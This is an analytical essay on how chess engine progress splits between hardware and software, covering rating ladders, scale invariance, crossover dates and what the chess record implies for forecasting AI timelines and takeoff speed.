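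Rebel's gain from hardware is suspiciously small. Hippke puts the increase in compute at about 200-fold, from 90,000 nodes a move to 17.5 million, so Rebel gained only 36 points per doubling. Houdini 3 would have gained about 780 points over the same range, based on its own self-play ladder extended slightly at the top. If self-play inflated that figure by half, the real gain would still be about 520 points, nearly twice Rebel's. Either Rebel makes poor use of modern computers, which would be evidence of adaptation, or the ratings are not comparable.

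The ratings are questionable. SSDF's games allow three minutes a move, so 90,000 nodes a move would be only 500 a second, while Stockfish 8 searches 6,200 a second on a slower Pentium. The 90,000 figure therefore probably comes from faster games, such as 40 moves in 15 minutes. If so, Rebel's 2415 rating came from games with eight times the thinking time, and compute actually increased about 24-fold. The 274 points are then 60 per doubling of compute, which is ordinary.

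Correcting for this at 60 points per doubling lowers Rebel's rating on the Pentium to about 2235 at the faster time limit. Hardware's contribution rises to about 454 of the 1,395 points, or 33%.

Hippke did not run Stockfish 13 on the Pentium, but his other measurements allow a rough estimate. In a separate test, Stockfish 13 with 20,000 nodes a move played about as well as Rebel with 16 million. The Pentium could probably search between 80,000 and 170,000 Stockfish nodes in 22.5 seconds, which is two or three doublings of 20,000. If Stockfish 13 gained 150 to 200 points per doubling, as Houdini did in this range, it would play at around 3,000 to 3,200.

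| | 90 MHz Pentium | Modern machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 as published, about 2235 after correction | 2689 |
| Stockfish 13 | about 3,000 to 3,200, estimated | 3630 |

The new machine thus adds about 430 to 630 points to Stockfish. With Rebel's published rating, the interaction is between 156 and 356 points, which would mean substantial adaptation. With the corrected rating, it is between −24 and 176 points and could well be zero.

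Other details of the experiment could cause errors of the same size. Hippke mixed ratings from two lists, and in his earlier post he put Stockfish 13 at 3544. Using that figure would cut hardware's published share from 23% to 17%. The server's speed and the time limit he reports also imply about 3 million nodes a move instead of 17.5 million. A clean version of the test would play all four combinations at the same time limit and include other engines of intermediate strength.

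### The remaining evidence for adaptation

Tests on very slow computers provide better evidence that new programs have a larger advantage on more powerful hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 on a 100 MHz 486 from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. But on the slower 386 machines, its lead over the engines of their day was smaller. Hippke's explanation is that very slow hardware can do very little, whatever the algorithm.

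A lead that shrinks on slower machines means a positive interaction, which the additive model rules out. Self-play may explain part of the shrinkage, because Hippke estimated the strength of slowed-down copies partly by playing them against faster ones, which makes the slow copies look weaker than they are. He also used older engines to calibrate the ratings, so self-play is unlikely to explain all of it.

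A poster in the forum thread *Hardware vs Software* suggested that a modern program might be no stronger than an old one on ancient hardware, because null-move pruning and late move reductions help only when the search is deep enough. Stockfish 8's poor results against ProDeo at shallow depths fit this idea, although those games gave both programs the same search depth, not the same compute. In *harware vs software advances*, Hull quoted a post in which Blass made the related prediction that new programs would do relatively better in long games than in fast ones. If so, the division between hardware and software also depends on the time limit.

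Memory was one of Christiano's concerns about Hippke's experiments. A commenter on Christiano's question argued that old programs used small tables of stored positions, while modern programs use very large ones. Hippke allowed both engines 128 megabytes, which was possible but uncommon on machines of the 486 era. He reported that the size of the table changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. Endgame tables matter a little more. Hippke estimated that the tables for positions with up to seven pieces add about 50 points, but they take up 140 terabytes, which nobody could have stored in 1995.

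Extra cores are a clearer case. According to Hippke, almost all engines before about 1996 could not use several processors or used them inefficiently. On the AMD 5950X, a program that uses one core leaves the other fifteen idle. Stockfish's programmers have worked hard on using many cores, and another commenter on Christiano's question said that its lead over other modern engines grows with the number of cores. This did not affect the Rebel match, in which each engine had a single core. A comparison that let each engine use all of a computer's cores would make the old program look worse.

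Neural networks depend even more on new hardware. One commenter pointed out that Stockfish's network needs more memory than a typical computer had in 1997. Another asked how much strength it loses on processors without modern vector instructions, which carry out several calculations at once. Leela's heavy losses on slow machines are consistent with this dependence.

For Go, one commenter on Christiano's question argued that neural networks had made such experiments misleading. KataGo, a Go program with a trained network, plays at a strong amateur level on one processor core while examining a single line of play per move. Older Go programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. The commenter credited the new hardware that made neural networks practical for this progress, since the search methods were comparatively old. KataGo depends on that hardware mostly for training, so changing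 the compute per move would not reveal the dependence.

A poster in *The future of computer chess* asked in November 2025 whether the use of graphics processors counts as a software jump or a hardware jump. Testing old and new programs on old and new machines doesn't answer this, because this method counts a trained network entirely as software.

### Why the published shares differ

One of the higher estimates of hardware's share comes from Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty. According to *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014), Hyatt compared the 1995 and 2010 versions of Crafty on the same hardware and found the newer one 360 points stronger. His experiments suggested that doubling the speed was worth about 80 points to Crafty, so a thousandfold increase added about 800, or 69% of the combined 1,160 points. Hyatt doubted that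 Crafty had really improved that much, but he expected the ratio to hold.

In their introduction, Erdil and Besiroglu describe a similar result from Tom Adamczewski's 2022 study of chess engines. They write that it found hardware "roughly twice as important as software", which means a hardware share of about 67%. Later in the paper, they write that hardware generally accounts for slightly more of the progress than software, in chess and in two other fields, which suggests a share only a little above half.

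Several other estimates are close to an even split. AI Impacts calls the chess estimates very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress. Grace found that across six areas of computing, gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so hardware's share was between a half and two thirds. A poster in the forum thread *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware* also called the split fairly even, with software slightly ahead.

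In April 2024 a poster in *The future of computer chess* recalled a study that credited software with 1,200 of the 1,800 rating points gained over 30 years. The figures are secondhand and from memory, so they deserve little weight.

Before running his experiments, Hippke guessed that software accounted for 70% of the progress, though he wrote the shares the wrong way round until Christiano queried them. He estimated that eight years of Stockfish development had added 700 points and hardware had added 375. For hardware, he assumed 70 points per doubling of compute and a 400-fold increase. But a 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, which would add about 600 points and make the split nearly even. With the eightfold increase he later used for 2013 to 2021, hardware would have added 210 points and software's share would have been 77%.

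| Estimate | Comparison | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Hyatt, reported by VandeWettering | Crafty, 1995 and 2010 | 69% |
| Adamczewski, reported by Erdil and Besiroglu | Engines at a fixed clock speed | about 67%, or slightly over half |
| Christiano | Compute needed for the 1995 championship | at least 64%, in doublings |
| AI Impacts | Four decades of chess programs | about half |
| Poster in *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware* | Not specified | slightly under half |
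| *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* | Stockfish 3 and 13 | 30 to 50% as published, 23 to 33% of the full improvement |
| Study recalled in *The future of computer chess* | 30 years of chess computers | 33% |
| Hippke | Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | 23% as published, about 33% after correction |

The 88% from the regression in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* doesn't belong in the table, because it includes any software progress that rose along with compute.

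Hyatt's calculation for Crafty and Hippke's for Stockfish have the clearest inputs, and different rates of hardware improvement explain most of the disagreement between them. The Crafty comparison covers 15 years, during which hardware speed doubled about ten times, or 0.67 times a year. The Stockfish comparison covers eight years, during which it doubled three times, or 0.38 times a year.

| | Elo per doubling | Doublings a year | Hardware, points a year | Software, points a year | Hardware's share |
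|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1995 to 2010 | 80 | 0.67 | 53 | 24 | 69% |
| Stockfish, 2013 to 2021 | 63 | 0.38 | 24 | 47 | 33% |

Hardware's share of progress fell from 69% in the Crafty comparison to 33% in the Stockfish comparison, and the lower Elo gain per doubling of compute explains only a small part of the fall. If Crafty's numbers are replaced with Stockfish's one at a time, the lower gain per doubling reduces the share to 64%, slower growth in compute reduces it to 50%, and faster software progress reduces it to 33%. The size of each step depends on the order of the replacements, but the lower gain per doubling has the smallest effect in any order.

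Software may seem to have sped up partly because of which programs were compared. Crafty's gain of 24 points a year is about half that of the best programs on CCRL since 2006, and the Stockfish comparison starts just as its programmers were catching up with Houdini. If software had also added 50 points a year in the earlier period, hardware's share for that period would have been 52%, and the later fall to 33% would be mainly due to slower growth in compute.

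## Whether chess progress is scale-free

Steiner wrote his formula to make a point about history. With a double logarithm in the compute term, he concluded, chess progress is not scale-free, because the crossover at t = 1 gives it a natural dividing line. Something is scale-free if it has no characteristic date, compute level or rating at which its behaviour changes. For chess, that could mean any of these:

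- Constant shares: hardware supplies the same share of the yearly gain at every date.
- A power law: each doubling of compute multiplies an engine's winning odds by the same factor, however much compute it already has.
- A constant compute factor: a given software improvement is worth the same multiple of compute at every level of play.

Steiner was talking about constant shares. It is easy to slide from one property to another, because the log model has all of them.

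### The log model against a flattening curve

A power law means the odds are proportional to C^α, where C is compute and α is a fixed exponent. Doubling C then multiplies the odds by 2^α, whether the engine starts with a thousand nodes or a billion. This is the log model restated in odds, and α is the Elo gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. Fogelson and colleagues describe a game as a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to its strength and a single draw decides the winner. At 70 points per doubling, a figure often quoted on chess forums, each doubling multiplies an engine's tickets by 10^(70/400), or about 1.5, and α is 0.58.

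Researchers sometimes assume this shape. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) computes Elo ratings for programs that never play each other, by counting which of two programs scores higher in each test environment. It then fits a straight line to Elo against log compute, on the grounds that Elo is already a logarithmic scale. But a logarithmic scale doesn't guarantee that the odds of winning follow a power law in compute.

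Houdini 3's ladder is such a curve. The table compares three of its rungs with the log model, assuming that software adds 47 points a year and compute doubles every two years.

| | Log model, any level | Houdini 3 from 2,000 nodes | Houdini 3 from 1 million | Houdini 3 from 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo per doubling | 70 | 303 | 93 | 78 |
| Factor by which a doubling multiplies the odds | 1.5 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
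| Compute factor equal to a year of software | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Hardware's share of the yearly gain | 43% | 76% | 50% | 45% |

Every row is constant in the log model and changes along Houdini's ladder. The rows also change under any other compute term that flattens, provided software keeps adding the same number of points a year. As the gain per doubling shrinks, each doubling multiplies the odds by a smaller factor, hardware contributes less, and an old program needs more doublings to make up a fixed software lead.

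Under other assumptions about software, the properties come apart.

| Model | Constant shares | Power law | Constant compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log compute term, steady software | yes | yes | yes |
| Log-log compute term, steady software | no | no | no |
| Log compute term, accelerating software | no | yes | yes |
| Log-log curve, software acts like a faster computer | yes | no | yes |
| Log compute term with adaptation | only by coincidence | yes, for each program | no |

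So Houdini's flattening curve rules out a power law for Houdini but does not by itself rule out constant shares. Equally, evidence for a power law would not show that the shares were constant. (With the product term used earlier for adaptation, the shares drift towards an even split, because the part of the gain that needs both better programs and bigger computers eventually swamps the rest.)

In small board games, the relation between rating and compute depends on which compute the experimenter varies. For training compute, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* gives an exponent of 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, or 66 points per doubling. In the game Hex, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* reports 500 points for each tenfold increase, or about 150 per doubling. Both figures describe the best programs at each level of training. The Hex paper also reports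 that the rating of a single trained program followed an S-shaped curve as its search increased from 1 node to 512. A chess ladder likewise varies the search of one program, so a bend in it is compatible with a straight line for the best programs of successive years.

### Whether software is worth a constant compute factor

Jones's programs have a nearly constant compute factor despite those S-shaped curves. On a 9×9 Hex board, ten times as much training let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, and this ratio stayed roughly the same until the search reached a single node. Better training thus behaved like a faster computer, as in the fourth row of the table.

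*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) of the compute C that the old method uses. An improvement is scale-invariant if f is the same at every C, and scale-dependent if f changes. The paper is about training language models. Replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer that current language models use cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one.

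*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same term slightly differently, calling software progress scale-invariant if it adds the same amount of capability at every compute budget. The two definitions agree when capability rises in a straight line with log compute, as it does in that paper's model, but they conflict when the curve flattens. Houdini with twice the nodes is, in effect, a program with a constant compute factor of two, and its lead over plain Houdini shrinks from 303 points to 78 as the node counts rise. Laskos noticed this and remarked that engines that scale equally well should converge in strength as they get more time.

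Stockfish's neural network fits neither definition. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, the network's sixteenfold advantage at high node counts vanishes at low ones. Meloni found that below 700 or 800 nodes a move, the old handwritten evaluation was as good as the network and sometimes better. Both the lead in points and the compute factor therefore start near their minimum and grow with the node count. Since the old evaluation ran about twice as fast, the network would have been a handicap in games at equal time on a very slow machine. The network is one improvement among many, but it was one of the biggest and is a clear case of adaptation.

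### A date for the crossover

If chess has a dividing line of the kind Steiner described, it should be possible to put a date on it. The yearly contributions of hardware and software are equal when

Elo per doubling = software's points per year / doublings per year

The speeds in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* imply that hardware speed doubled 16.1 times between 1989 and 2021, or 0.50 times a year. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, software gained 379 points over the eight years from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, or 47 points a year. At these rates, hardware and software contribute equally when a doubling of speed is worth 94 points (47.4/0.504).

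Houdini 3 gained 115 points when its nodes per move doubled from about half a million to a million, and 93 when they doubled again to two million. The balance therefore falls at one to two million nodes a move. The year in which computers reached that level depends on how long the engine thinks. At three minutes a move, the pace of the Swedish list, a million nodes requires about 5,700 nodes a second, and a 75 MHz Pentium of 1995 searched 6,200. At four seconds a move, the pace of CCRL's blitz list, one to two million nodes requires 256,000 to 512,000 a second. Interpolating between a Pentium III of 1999 and the 2021 machine suggests that computers reached those speeds between 2001 and 2004.

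So even on these assumptions, chess has no single crossover date. The change would fall in the mid-1990s for tournament games and in the early 2000s for blitz.

The calculation also assumes that computers sped up at a steady rate, but Hippke's speeds suggest that they did not. The next table therefore uses the doubling rate within each period. Beyond the range of Houdini's ladder, the table gives the range from the geometric, Laskos and log-log curves fitted earlier.

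| Period | Doublings a year | Hardware's points a year at three minutes a move | Hardware's points a year at four seconds a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 to 1995 | 0.44 | 59, falling to 40 | 123, falling to 83 |
| 1995 to 1999 | 1.09 | 99, falling to between 59 and 90 | 207, falling to 125 |
| 1999 to 2021 | 0.42 | 22 to 34, falling to between 7 and 23 | 48, falling to between 14 and 29 |

With software adding 47 points a year, it overtakes hardware only once in the blitz column, in about 1999. In the tournament column, software takes the lead in about 1993, loses it in 1995 and regains it in 1999. These changes of lead may not be real, because the yearly speeds are rough. If the typical machine of 1995 was twice as fast as Hippke's figure, hardware led continuously until about 1999. The slower growth after 1999 is more certain because it is based on a longer period.

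Several other assumptions matter as much as the thinking time.

The software figure comes from 2013 to 2021, and the calculation applies it to the 1990s. Crafty gained only 24 points a year from 1995 to 2010. If software in general had improved at about that pace, hardware would have kept its lead for longer.

The calculation combines Stockfish 8's speeds with Houdini 3's curve, so it treats a node of one as equal to a node of the other. It also uses Houdini, a program from about 2013, as a stand-in for the programs people ran in 1995. Stockfish 8's own ladder doesn't give a clear answer, because its gain per doubling crosses 94 points several times between about 30,000 and a million nodes.

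The 2021 machine has sixteen cores, and Hippke's speed figure appears to cover all of them. If each core supplies a sixteenth of the total, the speed of a single core doubled only 0.38 times a year. The balance is then at 125 points per doubling, which moves the dates to about 1991 for tournament games and 1998 for blitz.

Finally, Houdini's gains were measured in self-play, while the 379 points come from a rating list with many engines. Braun's matches suggested that true gains are about two thirds of self-play gains. If that holds for Houdini, 94 true points correspond to 141 self-play points, which Houdini reaches at around 110,000 nodes, and the dates become roughly 1987 and 1997. Using self-play on both sides, with the 631 points that the Stockfish developers measured between the same two versions, gives slightly earlier dates still.

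Most of these corrections move the crossover earlier, but slower software progress moves it later. The 1995 figure is best read as the middle of a range extending at least a decade on either side.

### Whether the rating scale is arbitrary

All of this measures progress in Elo points, which are only one way to express strength. The forum thread *Doubling of time control* includes a complaint about Komodo that better moves barely raise Elo, which suggests trying another scale. If the gains could stop shrinking on a different scale, the crossover might also disappear.

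It can't. The earlier reply to Felten's readers gave the reason in words, and the proof is short. Let the rating be any smooth function R(x, t) of x = ln(C) and the year t, and let x grow by g a year. The yearly gain is

dR/dt = (∂R/∂x)·g + ∂R/∂t

where the first term is hardware's contribution and the other is software's. Now replace R with a new scale S = φ(R), where φ is any smooth function whose slope is always positive, so that stronger players still get higher numbers. By the chain rule,

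dS/dt = φ′(R)·(∂R/∂x)·g + φ′(R)·(∂R/∂t)

The factor φ′(R) multiplies both contributions, so it cancels in their ratio. Hardware's share at any instant is therefore the same in Elo, in odds, or on any other scale that ranks players in the same order. If hardware and software contribute equally in 1995 on one such scale, they do so on all of them. This argument doesn't depend on the additive model.

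Hardware's and software's shares of progress don't depend on the rating scale, because they depend only on which combinations of program and machine are equally strong. Suppose better programs lower the logarithm of the compute needed for a given strength by m a year. Setting the change in R to zero gives m = (∂R/∂t)/(∂R/∂x). The ratio of hardware's contribution to software's is then g/m, where g is the yearly growth in the logarithm of available compute, and no rating appears in it. The crossover comes when programmers cut the compute needed for a given strength as fast as engineers add compute. If hardware doubles every two years, programmers must halve the compute needed every two years.

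Christiano's earlier factor of 50 between Fritz and Stockfish 8, over 21 years, is 0.27 halvings a year, which is slower than hardware. Hippke's factor of 32 between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, over eight years, is 0.63 halvings a year, which is faster than hardware. The reversal is therefore not an artefact of the Elo scale. But the two comparisons cover different periods as well as different levels of play, so software progress may have sped up over time.

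Shares over a long period do depend on the scale. A hypothetical engine gains 400 Elo points in each of two decades. Hardware supplies three quarters of every gain in the first decade and one quarter in the second, so its share over the twenty years is 50% in Elo. If progress is instead measured by the engine's odds against an opponent that was its equal at the start, hardware's share is 30%, because the odds rise from 1 to 10 in the first decade and from 10 to 100 in the second, which gives the second decade far more weight. If progress is measured by expected score against the same opponent, hardware's share is 67%, because the score rises from 50% to 91% in the first decade and only from 91% to 99% in the second.

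These figures are all correct, so a statement such as "hardware supplied half of the progress since 1985" is incomplete without a scale. Comparisons between two engines of very different strength also depend on the scale. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so expensive and cheap engines have converged when measured by win rate against humans, even though the gap in odds between them may still be wide.

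The proof does not answer a more awkward version of the objection. In November 2020 Laskos, in *Doubling of time control*, withdrew his earlier general statements about Elo per doubling, writing that it depends on the openings, the pool of opponents and how the rating program treats draws. His example was an engine that looks up perfect play for every position. It would never lose, but it might draw against weaker engines that an imperfect rival would beat by setting traps, so it could end up rated below that rival. Changing the opponents can therefore change the order of the players, which applying an increasing function to the ratings cannot do. It can also stretch software's gains more than hardware's. Stockfish's FAQ warns against comparing ratings from different pools.

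The invariance holds for the share at an instant, but not for the assumption that software improves at a constant pace. Software that adds a steady 47 Elo a year is accelerating when measured in odds and slowing down when measured in expected score. Nothing about chess requires the time term to be linear in Elo rather than on some other scale.

### Other flattening curves

The double logarithm was Steiner's guess, and it fits Houdini's ladder worse than a geometric decline does. A crossover doesn't require a double logarithm. If software keeps improving at the same pace and compute keeps doubling at the same rate, hardware starts to contribute less than software when the gain per doubling falls from above 94 Elo to below it. A curve that levelled off at 100 points per doubling would never produce a crossover, but Houdini's gain had already fallen to 78.

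What changes with the curve is when the crossover comes and how quickly the shares shift.

| Curve fitted to Houdini 3 | Compute at the crossover (nodes a move) | Date at three minutes a move | Hardware's share 20 years later | Date if software adds only 25 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, 12% a step | 1.1 million | 1995 | 22% | 2001 |
| Laskos's rule | 1.1 million | 1995 | 31% | about 2007 |
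| Log-log, C₀ = 100 nodes | 5.2 million | 1997 | 38% | about 2029 |

If software adds 47 points a year, the curves give crossover dates within two years of each other, because the crossover falls inside the range that Laskos measured. At 25 points a year, the crossover falls beyond that range, where a doubling is worth about 50 points, and the dates spread over nearly three decades. The crossover is most gradual on the log-log curve. Twenty years after it, hardware still contributes more than a third of the yearly gain, so "dominated by software" would be too strong a description.

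A ladder for Komodo in the same forum thread supports a geometric decline over the measured range. Eight successive doublings of speed added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points, an average drop of about 14% a step, close to Houdini's 12%. Komodo reached the balance point of 94 at the fifth doubling, which started from games of 160 seconds plus 1.6 seconds a move, or 5.6 seconds a move over a 40-move game. If Komodo searched a million nodes a second, it examined over five million nodes per move, several times Houdini's figure, so the node count at the balance point varies between engines.

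The fits diverge again beyond the measured range. If Komodo's gains kept falling by 14% with each doubling, all further doublings together would add about 320 points. Another forum member fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, which in this fit is only 97 points above the last measurement. The same data are therefore consistent with hardware's contribution either fading over decades or nearly vanishing within a few doublings.

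### What would keep the shares constant

The shares of hardware and software can stay constant even as a program's rating curve flattens, provided software's contribution falls in proportion to hardware's. This happens when better software has the same effect as a faster computer. Stockfish's slower rating gains since 2022 are consistent with this explanation.

Draws could have the same effect. Suppose hardware and software both steadily raise some underlying strength, and frequent draws compress that strength when it is converted to Elo. This compression is one of the increasing rescalings in the proof above, so it shrinks the points from hardware and software by the same factor and leaves their shares unchanged. This is a serious possibility, because most of the decline in the upper half of Houdini's ladder came from draws. The additive model would wrongly show a shift towards software,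 because in that model the compression reduces the compute term while the time term stays fixed.

Programmers could also move the bend. Suppose that each year's program has the same curve F, shifted towards higher compute by s and raised by h points:

Elo = F(ln(C) − s·t) + h·t

If programmers shift the curve as fast as compute grows, so that s = g, then ln(C) − s·t stays constant. Each program's curve still flattens with more compute, but the best program of each year sits at the same place on its own curve. A doubling of compute therefore always adds the same number of rating points on the machines of the day, and the shares of hardware and software never change. This resembles the shift that Hippke expected of future engines.

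*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses a strong form of this dependence for AI. In one of its models, better algorithms raise capability proportionally, but only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually level off at the square of that compute. The paper adds that developers may have produced algorithms suited to large computers because computers were growing. Similarly, chess programmers might have found more improvements for small machines if hardware had not improved. The rate of software progress on fixed hardware would then depend partly on the rate of hardware progress.

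The bend may have moved. Newborn's rule in the 1970s was 100 points per doubling, and forum members were still quoting about 70 in 2021. If each doubling reduced the gain by 12%, the 16 doublings that computers went through between 1989 and 2021 alone would have cut the gain for a fixed program by 87%. But the 70-point figure is weak evidence. Hippke called it forum wisdom, and his own ladder for Stockfish 8 was already below it at a million nodes. For Houdini, Laskos extrapolated a gain of 45 points at 40 moves in two hours on one core, and 25 points at 40 moves a week.

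A direct test would be to double the compute of each era's leading program, on a machine of the same era and at the same thinking time, and measure the gain against other programs of the day. If the gain were the same in every era, programmers would have offset the flattening, and Houdini's curve would be the wrong one to use for dating a crossover. If the gain fell by about 12% for each doubling that separated the eras, Houdini would be a fair stand-in for the programs of 1995.

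## What the chess record implies for forecasting AI

Steiner's formula came out of a dispute about how to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, had just attacked forecasts based on biology. These forecasts estimate how much computation a brain performs, or how much evolution used to produce one, and then use the trend in computing power to predict a date. In the comments, Carl Shulman and others defended using compute to forecast AI, and both sides cited chess as evidence.

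### Yudkowsky's case against hardware trends

Yudkowsky begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^13 operations a second. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec expected strong AI around 2010, when a supercomputer would reach that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, and no such AI appeared. Christiano and gwern thought this account was unfair to Moravec. Christiano quoted him as also expecting a $1,000 personal computer to reach the same speed by 2030, and took him to mean that AI would have its large effects sometime between 2010 and 2030.

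Whatever Moravec meant, Yudkowsky argues that AI's arrival date depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much hardware the task needs at that level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. Knowledge accumulates, so the hardware needed falls every year, by an unknown amount and from an unknown starting point. At some date the available hardware will exceed the hardware needed, but nobody can find that date from a graph of available hardware alone. He adds that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Machines use energy differently from brains, and he argues that they use computation differently too.

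The most recent forecast Yudkowsky criticized was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. The report did allow for better algorithms, by assuming that the compute needed halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky thought this halving time was so loosely constrained that it could be tuned until the answer looked plausible.

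In chess, software halved the compute needed for a given strength about every 3.7 years from Fritz to Stockfish 8, and about every 1.6 years from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13. Suppose today's programs would reach some goal with a million times today's compute, and hardware improvements double the available compute every two years. Hardware alone would take 40 years to reach the goal. If software also improved, the wait would be 26 years at the slower rate and 18 at the faster one. Ignoring software would therefore overestimate the wait by 14 to 22 years, while choosing the wrong one of these two rates would put the forecast off by eight.

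The factor of a million is the harder part. Chess programmers could measure how far engines trailed champions, because both had ratings on roughly the same scale. Forecasters of human-level AI had no such measurement in 2021, and Yudkowsky's objection is strongest on this point.

### Shulman's case for compute

Shulman recommended that forecasters model compute, labour and time together but give compute most of their attention, because it had grown far more than research labour. Steiner replied that fast growth in an input doesn't show that the input drives performance. For chess, Shulman's growth figures give the number of doublings but not how many rating points each one adds. If hardware speeds had doubled at a steady pace, they would have added about a quarter as many points in a given period at the top of Houdini's ladder as at the bottom.

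Shulman also cited experiments that swap old and new software and hardware, and the effects of sudden changes in computing, such as the arrival of graphics processors that could run general calculations. He thought these tended to show that hardware contributed more, especially if it is credited with the software ideas it made possible. The chess estimates support him less clearly, since they put hardware's share anywhere from 23% to about 70%. They also show that a share estimated for one program and period can be badly wrong for another. Applying the 69% from the Crafty comparison of 1995 to 2010 to Stockfish from 2013 to 2021 would have given an error of a factor of two.

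Compute can still help predict when progress will happen, even if it accounts for a small share of the gain. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm suits a limited range of compute. If so, and if programmers find a suitable algorithm soon after each new range becomes affordable, software may supply much of the gain while hardware determines when it comes. Xu proposed converting the compute of any future year into an equivalent amount for 2020's algorithms, using a ratio that grows smoothly with time.

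Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, doubted that such a ratio always exists. If 2020's algorithms run into steep diminishing returns, matching a later algorithm might take an astronomical amount of compute. An old engine on the geometric curve has this problem once it is far enough behind. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that 10^35 operations would probably be enough to build transformative AI with 2020's methods, and that Cotra gave this a 50% chance. Both judgments concern systems nobody has built, so they don't settle whether the ratio exists.

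Steiner thought software might change the hardware needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves. Nothing in the chess record is on that scale. The measured factors are 32, 50 and at least 1,000, or about 1.5, 1.7 and at least 3 orders of magnitude, over periods of 8 to 21 years.

### Twenty years of future chess software

Christiano used chess to think about the speed of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff could be very fast if one project improved its software faster than its rivals could respond. Christiano imagined a chess project that went back to 1995 with software from twenty years later. By his Fritz comparison, it could have matched the leading program with a fiftieth of the compute.

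A factor of 50 equals about 11 years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years. *Measuring hardware overhang* gives a similar figure of about ten years, because modern algorithms needed two orders of magnitude less compute to match Deep Blue's strength. Hippke expected future algorithms to use the hardware of the day more efficiently by another two to three orders of magnitude.

The same bounded advantage in compute can be enough to win almost every game. If the time travellers spent as much compute as the leader, they would have the equivalent of 5.6 extra doublings. At 100 to 200 rating points per doubling, they would lead by 560 to 1,120 points, which corresponds to an expected score between 96% and 99.8%.

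The factor also depends on whether we reduce the stronger program's compute or increase the weaker program's to make their ratings equal. Suppose the leader searches 256,000 nodes a move and follows Houdini's curve, while the future program is stronger by the same number of points at every level of compute. To match the leader with a fiftieth of the compute, the future program must be about 1,100 points stronger. The leader would then need roughly 7,000 times its own compute to make up that difference on the log-log curve fitted to Houdini, and on the geometric curve it could never do so. If better software instead has the same effect as a faster computer, the factor is 50 in both cases.

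Christiano's figure therefore limits how little compute the newcomer can use to match the leader, but not how much the leader would need to match the newcomer. The figure is also specific to 1995, and Christiano noted that the ratio would be much more extreme with Deep Blue as the leader. Judging by Fruit's defeat, a project that arrived in 2005 with software from fifteen years in the future would have had an advantage of more than a factor of 1,000, equivalent to at least twenty years of hardware progress.

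Adaptation works the other way, because software written for future machines helps less on old ones. Stockfish's neural network, for instance, gives no advantage below about 700 nodes a move. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies this idea to AI that automates its own research. Economists usually model capability as the quality of the algorithms times training compute, and they infer quality from the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. In the paper's alternative model, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them, so a sudden leap in algorithms would bring a limited gain until developers had accumulated more compute.

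### Whether chess is a fair sample

A commenter on Christiano's proposal for chess experiments thought that the choice of game would largely determine the result. The commenter took the unusual length of the chess record as a sign of unusually slow progress, and its consistency as a sign that chess had been selected for lacking a big breakthrough. The commenter said that for some other problems a single paper had cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude, while for others nearly all the improvement came from hardware. Chess would be informative about advanced AI only if someone could give a reason to think the two are close together in that range.

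Christiano agreed that board games offer an obvious first approach, so work on them began early. But he knew of very few breakthroughs of that size on problems people already cared about, because researchers had usually made such breakthroughs before the problem mattered. He thought one could also describe machine learning as an accumulation of little tricks. He offered to pay for similar studies of other problems, including factoring numbers. He expected someone who had learned about several fields to forecast a new one better than someone who dismissed each of them as unrepresentative.

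Grace worried that selection might bias the rate in the opposite direction. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that she advised readers to treat her rates of software progress as optimistic, because people notice fast-moving problems more and a problem with a good measure is likely to improve faster. Both kinds of selection are plausible. The commenter has a better case about the steadiness of the chess record.

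In a conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero played Go about 3,200 Elo points better than a leading program of 2012. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for extra hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, he put AlphaZero about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts found no jump that large in chess. Felten's chart of steady chess progress left out AlphaZero, which also plays chess, and readers of his Princeton CITP post objected.

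Christiano's explanation was that hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind. In chess, a large community of programmers had worked on small improvements for decades, so a newcomer had less left to find. If he is right, progress in a heavily funded field such as AI should look more like progress in chess than in Go. But this argument rests on only two games, and a new idea can bring unexpected progress even in a crowded field.

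### Old and new solvers for logic problems

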